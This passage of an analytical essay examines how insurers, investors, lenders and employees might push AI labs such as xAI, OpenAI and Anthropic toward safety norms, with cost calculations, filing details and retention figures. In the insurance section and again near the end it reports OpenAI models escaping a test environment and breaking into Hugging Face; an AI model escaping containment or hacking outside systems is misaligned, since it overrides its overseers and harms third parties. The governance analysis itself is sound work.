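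AIUC-1 is a standard for agents, so an insurer would probably need another one to judge how a lab trains a frontier model or decides to release it. The low limits are also a problem, because an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $50 billion accident than a $50 million one. It will therefore concentrate on frequent, moderate claims, and a lab could satisfy it while neglecting the risks that the voluntary norms mainly address.

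Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insurers' ability to cover AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that existing policies were already paying some AI claims and expected a dedicated market to develop, as it had for cyber risk. The specialist policies give this view some support. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and it still did little to improve security.

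### What the big labs can buy

The largest labs cannot get nearly as much insurance as they might need to cover lawsuits against them. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times story summarized by Insurance Journal (2025). Another source told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. Even $300 million was only 0.5% of the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors, a total given in Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

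Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by one count (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), enough to pay that settlement many times over.

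SpaceX does not typically insure its satellites, payloads or launch vehicles, Moneywise reports. Intelligent Insurer's *Flying naked* (2026) describes the company as underinsured and ready to pay for losses itself. In its *S-1/A*, SpaceX warned that it could continue to face claims and investigations over harmful or inaccurate output from its chatbot, Grok.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

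Insurers have some data on ordinary AI lawsuits. The cumulative number of US cases involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to the specialist insurer Testudo. But the losses vary too widely to give a useful average, from the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers have no claims history for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

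The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI in 2025 against nine standard criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. AI failed three outright, including the one on maximum possible loss. A fault in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once, but insurance normally relies on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

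Another failure was that insurers know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI. Insurers have the same problem with the labs. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organizations, a reasonable precaution against hackers that also kept most underwriters from examining it. Analysts at Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded that restricted releases and outdated public tests left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

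The labs' contracts also reduce their need for insurance. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, except mainly for intellectual property claims. So if a model's mistake injures someone, for example, the customer bears most of the loss. CSIS reports that even large businesses accept such terms because only a handful of companies sell frontier models.

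A contract cannot limit what a lab owes to people or companies that did not sign it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power to strengthen community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report. Cases like this could eventually make labs want more insurance, although Verisk was already drafting insurance exclusions for AI agents in July.

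### A policy SpaceX could lose and one a small lab could not

Suppose SpaceX held a $300 million policy, the largest reported for OpenAI, and raised $75 billion in its June 2026 share sale, the bottom of the range expected in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026). The policy's limit would be 0.4% of the money raised. SpaceX also had a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), so it has already absorbed about sixteen times that limit in one year.

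Losing the policy would cost SpaceX even less than this suggests, because it would lose $300 million only if it faced a claim that large, and it would save the premium. If refusing a safety norm is worth $200 million a year to the company, as assumed earlier, then even if the insurer was certain to cancel, complying would make financial sense only if the chance of a full claim each year was more than two-thirds.

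The small lab from the earlier example, with $60 million in revenue and a $3 million testing bill, is much more exposed. Suppose customers worth $24 million a year require it to carry $25 million of liability cover, and its bank can demand immediate repayment of a $15 million loan if the cover lapses. If the insurer requires the testing, a one-in-eight chance that it would cancel the cover for non-compliance puts an expected $3 million a year of customer revenue at risk, enough to match the testing bill. The bank's demand could also put the lab out of business if it has only $5 million in cash.

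These requirements are already common elsewhere. The insurance broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns builders that the new AI exclusion could affect whether they comply with their contracts and qualify to bid. A hospital or bank could similarly require its AI supplier to hold a policy that depends on independent testing.

A single insurer that doesn't require testing could undermine this. If it offered the lab the same cover for an extra $1 million, the lab would switch and save $2 million. Customers would therefore have to specify the test as well as the amount of cover.

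### When the loss is bigger than the company

A company can lose only what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more. Imagine a lab with $2 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $12 billion in damage. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. It would reduce the expected damage to society by $96 million a year, but the lab's own expected loss by only $16 million, so the lab has no financial reason to buy it.

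Compulsory insurance could close the gap if an insurer sold the full amount and priced it accurately, because adopting the safeguard would then lower the lab's premium by much more than the safeguard costs. But no insurer sells close to $12 billion of AI cover. A more realistic law might require $500 million and make the other labs jointly responsible for the rest.

| Who would pay | Share of the damage | Expected yearly saving from the safeguard |
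|---|---|---|
| The lab | $2 billion | $16 million |
| Its insurer | $0.5 billion | $4 million |
| The other labs | $9.5 billion | $76 million |
| Total | $12 billion | $96 million |

The other labs would now save more than the safeguard costs, so they would have a strong reason to insist on it.

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers made clear they would not cover nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. In rough outline, the act requires each operator to carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes to a second layer of compensation, and the federal government backs both layers. Utilities therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety, much as they do through the mutual insurer that received Peach Bottom's bad ratings. The act also limits the industry's total liability,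 which weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, like that required of nuclear plant operators. In July 2026 a report by AIUC, several insurance companies, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation outlined a version in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool would provide tens of billions more.

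CSIS points out that reactors are easier to insure than AI models. There are about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. A law could address part of this by requiring the few labs that train frontier models to carry the insurance. Courts would still have to decide whether a particular model caused each loss, and Congress would have to define in advance which failures the pool covers.

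A pool would also need to charge careless labs more, or careful ones would subsidize them. It would have to be compulsory, because a holdout could stay out of a voluntary pool. An independent body would have to inspect the labs, because they compete with each other.

### Signs that insurance is not working

- **Blanket exclusions.** Insurers use the same wording for every model and offer no way to regain cover by improving safety. Customers then either stop using AI or carry the risk themselves, and the lab hears nothing from the insurer about its testing.
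- **Self-insurance.** OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and funds to cover its own risks. A captive can help a lab set money aside, but it is unlikely to cancel its owner's policy. Reserves for lawsuits have the same weakness.
- **Paper audits.** The lab chooses and pays the auditor, who reads its policies without testing the model, and nobody ever fails. Such audits could prove as ineffective as the certification of chemical plants.

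The legal scholar Gabriel Weil compares paid AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling risky investments shopped around for a favorable rating. Connecticut plans to license up to five independent verifiers of AI systems from July 2027, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence when defending a lawsuit. CSIS recommends this model and argues that public licensing and bans on owning shares in audited companies would keep the verifiers honest. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea, funded CSIS's report.

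Licensing should help, but a company could still pick the most lenient of the five. Before relying on an audit, a customer could ask the insurer how many applicants have failed it and whether the insurer has ever cancelled a policy because of a failed audit.

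## Using investors

Investors have far more money to withhold than insurers do. In June 2026, SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public, which is 250 times the largest AI insurance cover reported for OpenAI. But most investors lose much of their influence once they have paid, and SpaceX's investors had less than usual because Elon Musk kept control of the votes.

### What investors can do, and until when

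| Choice | Who can use it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Set conditions before investing | Funds and lenders that negotiate directly with the company | When they hand over the money, unless the contract gives them continuing rights |
| Ask questions during a share sale | Anyone, though large buyers and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) carry most weight | When the company sets the price |
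| Vote and file proposals | Shareholders who meet the rules on size and length of holding | Never, but a founder with most of the votes can always defeat them |
| Sell | Any holder whose shares are free to trade | Once the holder has sold |
| Sue over misleading disclosure | Investors who lost money because of a false or incomplete statement | For a prospectus, generally one year after discovery and at most three years after the sale |

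Lenders can impose longer-lasting conditions than most shareholders can. A loan agreement usually contains covenants, promises that the borrower must keep until it repays the money. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports debts of $29.1 billion at the end of March and warns that lenders could demand early repayment if the company broke their terms. A covenant to publish a system card with every new model would bind SpaceX no matter how many votes Musk had.

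The share sale made this harder, because a company that can raise money from shareholders can pay off a lender whose conditions it dislikes. Fortune (2026) reported before the sale that SpaceX had committed more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds, partly to repay debt held by xAI's investors and others.

### Two letters before the sale

In May 2026 a new nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, warned investors in a letter about "unpriced risks" at xAI. Steven Adler and Page Hedley, both formerly of OpenAI, founded Guidelight to set safety benchmarks for AI labs. Encode AI, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also signed the letter.

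WIRED reports that the groups wanted SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing frontier models. This was a fair question because SpaceX had just agreed to rent much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. The groups said xAI should publish a safety and governance plan if it intended to continue.

The letter made safety relevant to people who might not care about it for its own sake. At least 37 state and territorial attorneys general had demanded that xAI protect women and children after Grok produced sexualized images of them. Hedley argued that xAI's incidents and the regulatory attention they drew were "far out of proportion to its market share". Adler asked what it would cost xAI to manage its risks responsibly if it stayed at the frontier. The groups also acknowledged recent improvements, including an expanded agreement to let the government test xAI's models before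 release.

But the risks they described were small next to SpaceX's total value. The February merger had valued xAI at $250 billion. If a scandal wiped out a tenth of that, the loss would be $25 billion, or about 1.4% of the $1.78 trillion valuation at which SpaceX sold its shares. An investor could agree with the whole letter and still buy the stock for SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

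The other letter came from much larger investors. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re*, wrote on behalf of New York City's and New York State's public pension funds and CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund. Together they managed more than $1 trillion. They made six requests:

- Give every share one vote, or end the insiders' extra votes within seven years.
- Remove any rule that Musk could lose his posts only with his own consent.
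- Have a majority of independent directors, and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.
- Drop mandatory arbitration of shareholders' claims.
- Drop the rule that shareholders need 3% of the company to sue on its behalf.
- Let independent directors and outside shareholders approve major deals with Musk's other companies.

None of these requests was about testing AI models, but several would have given shareholders a way to press for testing later. The funds could not credibly threaten to avoid the stock, because much of their money tracks stock market indexes. They wrote that SpaceX would become "an unavoidable holding" once the indexes included it.

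SpaceX published its filing a week later. Tully (2026) found in *‘It’s crazy’* that the filing contained every provision the funds had objected to. He also quoted a securities lawyer, Joseph Lucoski, who thought the exchanges would have rejected such one-sided terms from a smaller company.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

SpaceX's filing discussed Grok's image scandal before either letter appeared. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported in April that a draft mentioned allegations about explicit images made without consent and sexualized images of children. SpaceX said the resulting inquiries could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". The letters therefore deserve little credit for that disclosure.

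In the public version, SpaceX also warned about modes designed to make Grok less restrained. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a passage naming "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, only partly because of Grok.

The June amendment partly answered Guidelight's question about xAI's plans. SpaceX said it was selling unused computing capacity while still investing heavily in its own AI products. It also disclosed that Grok's downloads and user activity had fallen at times.

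SpaceX was much less specific about the gravest risks. Its main warning about Grok's output covered false and defamatory content, discrimination, cyberattacks and threats to people's safety, but did not name biological weapons or loss of human control. This may be because a prospectus is meant to warn investors about losses to the company, and a harm that falls mostly on strangers can look minor by that measure.

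### Who controls the votes

SpaceX has dual-class shares, a structure in which insiders' shares carry more votes than those sold to the public. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten. Musk owned almost 94% of Class B, counting shares he could acquire through options.

| Musk's share of the votes | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Counting his options | 85.1% | 84.4% |
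| Without his options | Not given on this basis | 82.4% |

Press reports before the filing had put the later figure at 79%. The final prospectus put it at 82.4%, according to Orthogonal's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The fall from 85.1% to 82.4% exaggerates what Musk gave up in the largest share sale in history, because only the first number includes his options. Measured the same way before and after, he gave up 0.7 percentage points.

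The public bought about 556 million Class A shares for $75 billion. These shares carry less than 1% of the votes, so the buyers have almost no say in how SpaceX runs Grok.

Class B shareholders also elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chair. The White House Accord asks each company to have an independent board committee review its AI controls. SpaceX can form one, but Musk can replace a majority of the board on which its members would serve. Nasdaq also exempts companies controlled by one person from its requirement that a majority of directors be independent.

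Investors can still file proposals, but SpaceX requires them to have held $1 million of its shares, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months before the meeting. Someone who bought in the June sale would qualify only for meetings from mid-December 2026 onward. Federal rules have let an investor file with as little as $2,000 of stock held for three years.

SpaceX also requires the proposer to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk alone has more than that, so on a literal reading the proposer could meet this condition by asking only him, though that wouldn't mean the proposal would pass.

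### How AI proposals have done elsewhere

Shareholders have already voted on AI at several large companies. In 2024, shareholders asked Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation. Each proposal won about 17% of the vote.

The Meta proposal had more support among other shareholders than its total suggests. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes, and the proposal won roughly half of the rest. At Apple, which has only one class of shares, a request for a report on the company's use of AI received about 37% of the vote that year.

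Most such shareholder proposals are advisory, so a company can ignore even a majority vote. But a large minority vote in favor shows directors that their ordinary investors are unhappy, and a company may publish a report to avoid another vote. These proposals were only requests for reports, so they are weak evidence that shareholders could persuade a lab to delay a profitable model. None tested support for measures against bioweapons risk.

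A shareholder vote at SpaceX could only show publicly what investors think, and the most useful number would be the share of non-Musk votes in favor. An investor would also do better to ask for something precise, such as publication of xAI's risk tiers, than for a general report on responsible AI.

### Why the sale succeeded anyway

Orders for SpaceX's shares reportedly exceeded $250 billion, more than three times what it was selling. If those orders were genuine, SpaceX could have lost 70% of them and still sold every share. Investors often ask for more shares than they want in a popular sale, so real demand was probably lower, but SpaceX could still easily have replaced any buyer who insisted on safety conditions.

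SpaceX's shares rose 19%, from $135 to a close of $160.95 on June 12, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026).

The rise doesn't show that investors thought Grok was safe, nor does it show how much weight they gave to xAI's testing. New shares often rise on their first day, and buyers were valuing the whole company. Some analysts were skeptical of the price. Morningstar valued SpaceX at only $780 billion, and its analysts listed regulation and the cost of building AI among many risks.

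An index fund holds whatever companies are in its index, so its manager cannot refuse to invest in a company because it lacks a safety framework. Mealha (2026) explains in *SpaceX makes its Nasdaq debut after the largest public offering in history* that Nasdaq had introduced a faster route into its Nasdaq-100 index in May, and had also dropped a requirement that companies make at least 10% of their shares available to the public. Only 3% to 4% of SpaceX's shares were available at first. Analysts expected funds tracking the index to have to buy at least $7 billion of them.

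The S&P 500 kept stricter rules, including a 12-month wait and a profitability test, which keep SpaceX out until at least mid-2027. An index provider could go further and demand better voting rights, as S&P did from 2017 to 2023, when it refused to add companies with more than one class of shares to the S&P 500. A similar rule about safety disclosure would affect far more investment than a letter from any one fund, though index providers would probably resist judging AI safety.

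Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) argues that investors have the most leverage while a company is still writing the terms of its share sale. That seems right, but the SpaceX sale shows that they can have little leverage even then, because the companies investors most want to own are the least likely to accept their conditions.

### Why selling shares seldom hurts

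When an investor sells shares, another investor buys them, and the company keeps the money it received in the original sale. Selling can hurt the company only if it lowers the share price enough to raise the company's cost of capital, the return that investors require before they will provide new money.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out how large this effect should be in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). In simplified form, if the shunned companies' shares are about as volatile as the market:

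Rise in cost of capital ≈ *m* × *d* × *e* / (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*²)

Here *m* is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, *d* is the shunned companies' share of the market, *e* is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse to hold the shunned companies, and *r* is the correlation between the shunned companies' returns and those of other companies.

The effect is usually small because of the last term. When some investors sell, the others have to hold more of the shunned shares and less of everything else. If the shunned shares mostly rise and fall with other shares, this adds very little risk, so the remaining investors need only a slightly higher return.

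Suppose investors with 2% of all wealth refuse to hold a quarter of the market, the correlation is 0.93, and *m* is 6%. Then

6% × 0.25 × 0.02 / 0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.004%

That is about $3 million a year on $75 billion of new money. The earlier examples assumed that refusing a safety norm was worth $200 million a year to SpaceX, so this boycott would not be enough to make it comply. To raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, investors holding 83% of all investors' wealth would have to join the boycott. Berk and van Binsbergen similarly estimated that the current effect is less than a hundredth of a percentage point and that a one-point effect would require more than 80% of wealth.

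They also checked whether companies' share prices or cost of capital changed when an ethical index added or removed them, and detected no change. They concluded that investors who want to change a company should hold its shares and vote. This advice is reasonable for most companies but doesn't help much at SpaceX.

The campaign against apartheid produced similar evidence. Universities and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and many of those companies left the country. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found no clear effect on the share prices of the companies involved or on South Africa's financial markets. The campaign may still have influenced governments or public opinion, which the study did not measure.

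The best contrary evidence comes from tobacco, alcohol and gambling. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that pension funds and similar institutions held less of these "sin" stocks than of comparable stocks. The sin stocks also returned about 3 percentage points more a year, which suggests that companies had to offer investors more to hold them. On $75 billion, 3 points would cost $2.25 billion a year, easily enough to outweigh the assumed gain from refusing a norm.

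Some of that extra return may have other causes. Tobacco companies faced a serious risk of lawsuits, and investors would want compensation for that even if nobody objected to smoking. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later argued in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) that the companies' profitability and how much they invested could explain the extra return. Even if Hong and Kacperczyk were right, their finding came from industries that large institutions had avoided for decades, whereas in 2026 investors were competing to buy into AI companies.

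A public sale can still draw attention to a problem, and a fund may not want to profit from a company it considers reckless. But a fund that sells loses its vote and its place in meetings with managers. Before selling, it should state its conditions for keeping the shares and say what would lead it to reinvest.

### A private lab that needs money

Investors can do much more when a private lab is running short of cash. Take the small lab from the earlier examples, which would have to spend $3 million a year on testing. Suppose it is worth $400 million and needs to raise $100 million. An investor offers the money for a 20% stake, on condition that the lab follows the safety norms for the next three years.

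| If the investor withdraws | Loss to existing owners | Chance of withdrawal needed |
|---|---|---|
| Another investor offers the same terms | Nothing | The threat cannot work |
| Another investor wants 25% for the same money | $25 million | 36% |
| Nobody else invests and the lab fails | $400 million | 2.25% |

The three years of testing would cost $9 million. In the middle case, the owners would keep 75% instead of 80% of a company worth $500 million after the investment, a loss of $25 million. The condition is worth accepting if they think there is more than a 36% chance that the investor means it.

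An investor can keep some of this leverage after signing by paying in stages. It might pay half the money at once and the rest after an outside evaluator confirms that the lab has tested its next model and published the results. It could also ask for a board seat and the right to see reports of serious incidents. Without terms like these, the lab could stop testing as soon as the money arrived.

Investors' conditions usually fail because another fund offers money without them, as investors did for SpaceX on a much larger scale. Several funds could agree on standard terms, but competition law may limit such agreements. A lab that needs money is also tempted to release models early, so an investor who demands both careful testing and rapid growth may get only rapid growth.

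### What the disclosure achieved

The questions did not stop the sale, and some came too late to affect it. On June 16, four days after trading began, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that the filing had left out the departures of most of xAI's co-founders. SOC, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, asked whether SpaceX should have checked if those departures had reduced xAI's value. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), so it could ask the regulator to act but could not vote or sue as a shareholder.

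The filing still gave critics facts that xAI never had to publish as a private company, and they need those facts to judge which threats SpaceX might take seriously.

A prospectus also carries legal risks that a voluntary pledge does not. SpaceX told investors that "we devote significant resources to develop, test, and maintain our AI technologies". Guidelight's letter had cited a Washington Post report that xAI had only two or three people working on safety in January. Both statements could be true, since engineers outside a safety team also test models. Courts also often treat words like "significant" as too vague to be false. A specific claim, such as that every model had passed a particular bioweapons test, would be much easier to challenge.

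Disclosure can protect the company as well. Investors who bought after reading about Grok's image scandal will struggle to argue that SpaceX hid it.

SpaceX has also made suing harder. Under its rules, shareholders must take disputes to the Texas Business Court first, and to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer the case there. They give up jury trials and cannot bring class actions unless SpaceX agrees. If more than three similar claims reach arbitration within three years, the later ones must wait for the first. An investor with a small loss will rarely find it worth suing alone.

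To sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf, a shareholder or group needs 3% of all shares, worth about $53 billion at the sale price. The pension funds thought Musk was probably the only person who could meet that threshold. Funds linked to Antonio Gracias hold about 3.8% and could also qualify, but Gracias is a director himself.

These rules do not bind the SEC, which can bring its own case over a misleading filing. SpaceX must also keep filing annual and quarterly reports, so investors can compare what it says about Grok with Grok's model cards and with what it said in June. If xAI has another serious incident, they can check whether SpaceX had described such an incident as merely possible when one had already happened.

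## Using employees and recruits

SpaceX could easily replace an investor who insisted on safety conditions, but people who can build a frontier model are much scarcer than money. The data company Zeki counted only 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The true number may be somewhat higher, because Zeki relied on public information.

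Recruits can refuse to join a lab, and employees can leave it, organize inside it, or report wrongdoing to someone who can act. Refusing to join usually requires the least sacrifice, while reporting wrongdoing can end their careers.

### Declining to join

A candidate who refuses a job offer puts pressure on the lab if they are hard to replace and tell the recruiter why. A lab that isn't told why will probably assume that someone else offered more money. The candidate gives up the difference in pay between this job and the next best one, which may be small for someone with several good offers.

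Candidates can also set conditions before signing, when they, like investors, have more influence than they will afterward. A safety researcher could ask for a written right to publish test results, or for a named executive who must answer objections before a release.

Many people will accept lower pay from an employer they approve of. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested this on workers who did not know they were in an experiment. Burbano first offered a one-minute task interpreting an image to 434 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very short online jobs. Workers who had read about the employer's gifts to charity would do it for 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents the others wanted, but the difference was only marginally significant. The effect was largest among the best-rated workers, who gave up most of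 the extra pay they otherwise demanded.

In the second test, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Those who read that the company wanted to help the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 the others bid. The gap shrank to about $30 when Burbano excluded a few very high bids and adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, so social responsibility may not account for all of the effect.

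*Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (Rauter, 2025) describes a later study of ordinary jobs in Brazil. Rauter and his colleagues asked users of a large job-matching platform to rate invented advertisements, some of which mentioned the employer's environmental, social or governance practices. Job-seekers valued that mention as much as extra pay worth 10% of the average wage. College graduates cared more than others, which is relevant to AI labs, but opinions also differed by race and politics.

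None of these studies involved AI safety. But if the 10% figure applied to a holdout with 1,000 researchers earning an average of $1 million a year, it would have to pay them $100 million a year more than a lab they approved of would. That is half of the $200 million that refusing a norm was worth to SpaceX in the earlier examples, so the extra pay alone would not make the holdout comply.

Some labs can afford far larger premiums. In 2025 Meta offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years, according to Fortune (2025). CTech reports that several OpenAI researchers dismissed the figures as overblown and that Meta executives said only a handful of people got such offers. But a lab that needs only a handful of people can pay enough to overcome almost any preference they have for a careful employer.

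Keeping those people is harder. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not match Meta's salaries, yet Anthropic kept more of its staff than its main rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

| Lab | Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who remained two years later | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left |
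|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic's reputation for safety probably helps, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much. A fast-growing company will hire many people for each one it loses, and Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year. Some recruits also wanted shares before the company went public. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried about people joining for the money.

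DeepMind's decline may be better evidence that a lab's practices affect recruitment. Nolan reports that it coincided with tighter rules on publishing research, and many of the lab's scientists had joined to publish. But rivals were also offering them a lot of money.

### Leaving

Departures have the most effect when many people threaten to leave together and have somewhere else to work. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. The employees had overruled the board, but not for the sake of safety. Three board members who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

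A lab can ignore one person leaving much more easily than a group. That person may also give up shares they were promised but haven't yet received. An engineer on an H-1B work visa who quits usually has only 60 days to find another employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares after the press exposed it.

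xAI lost people on a much larger scale. All eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders had left by late March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Most went after SpaceX bought the company on February 2, including Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety. By the Washington Post's count, xAI had only two or three safety staff even in January. By early 2026 xAI had also lost its head of product safety and Norman Mu, whose team had worked on its first risk management framework and model cards.

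### Did safety drive people out of xAI?

Some former xAI employees have criticized the company's approach to safety. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites one who told The Verge that many colleagues were disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. Another said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a former employee who called safety a "dead org" at xAI, but who also complained that the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase".

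Musk said he had restructured the company to make it faster and had to part with some people. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). That account is consistent with the complaints about safety, since a company in a hurry is less willing to spend time on testing.

Safety concerns are a weaker explanation for the co-founders' departures. The critics were anonymous, and Ba left on friendly terms, promising to "stay close as a friend of the team", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports tension over demands to improve the models' performance. The merger was also a natural time for founders to move on. Safety concerns probably drove out some staff, but there is little evidence that they drove out most of the founders.

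On March 12 Musk wrote that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). He had already acknowledged that Grok trailed its main rivals, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI recruited two engineers from Cursor and contacted applicants it had rejected. SpaceX's option to buy Cursor could bring in a whole team at once.

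The departures may have slowed xAI down, but it still released three new versions of Grok between July and September. It published model cards more promptly but no longer had public limits for release. Mu might have resisted dropping those limits if he had stayed. But xAI was also rewriting the framework to use the EU code's terms, so his absence may have made no difference.

### How leaving can make a holdout worse

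Imagine a lab with 100 researchers, 30 of whom would object to releasing an untested model. If 15 of the objectors resign and only two of their replacements share their concerns, the number of objectors falls to 17. The lab still has 100 researchers, but its managers face less opposition.

*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) found evidence of this kind of sorting. In Swiss data, industries that people considered immoral paid more, even after controlling for many differences between workers and jobs. In laboratory experiments, participants who had earlier shown less concern about acting morally took more of the jobs that required dishonesty.

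One experiment closely resembles the choice of whether to work at a lab that can fill any vacancy. The number of jobs was fixed, so refusing one did not prevent any harm, but someone who accepted could pay to reduce the harm. People with stronger moral concerns still tended to avoid the harmful jobs. More encouragingly, workers in those jobs chose to reduce harm more often than workers in beneficial jobs chose to increase the benefit.

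A critic who can delay a release or insist on a test has a good reason to stay. But a critic who stays also helps build the product and lends the company credibility. It would help to decide in advance what would justify resigning, such as the release of a major new model without bioweapons tests, because people can easily get used to one small compromise after another.

### Organizing inside

Collective protest works best when many valuable employees object to something the company can give up without losing much. Organizers risk their jobs and promotions, but a large group is harder to punish than one critic.

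Employee pressure had its best-known success at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which Google was building AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was small by Google's standards, so the company had little reason to keep fighting its own engineers over it.

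The victory did not last. Other contractors continued the work on Maven, and in 2022 Google won a share of a major Pentagon cloud contract. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. It dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025 and accepted the Pentagon's AI contract that July. The Maven protesters had changed a company policy, which managers could reverse once military work became more attractive.

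During the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist military pressure for looser restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Organizing across rival labs was a sensible response to the problem with Maven, where other companies took over the work that Google gave up. But the signatories could not bind their employers, both of which were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

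A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it on the first day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said that no lab can credibly slow down alone, which is much the same reason Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave for the company dropping its pause pledge.

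The letter did not ask any company to pause or change its practices. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so most staff at their companies could probably sign without much risk, although 267 people chose to remain anonymous. The letter quickly gained political attention, and by August 4 it had more than 1,300 signatures and the support of a Democratic congressman, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

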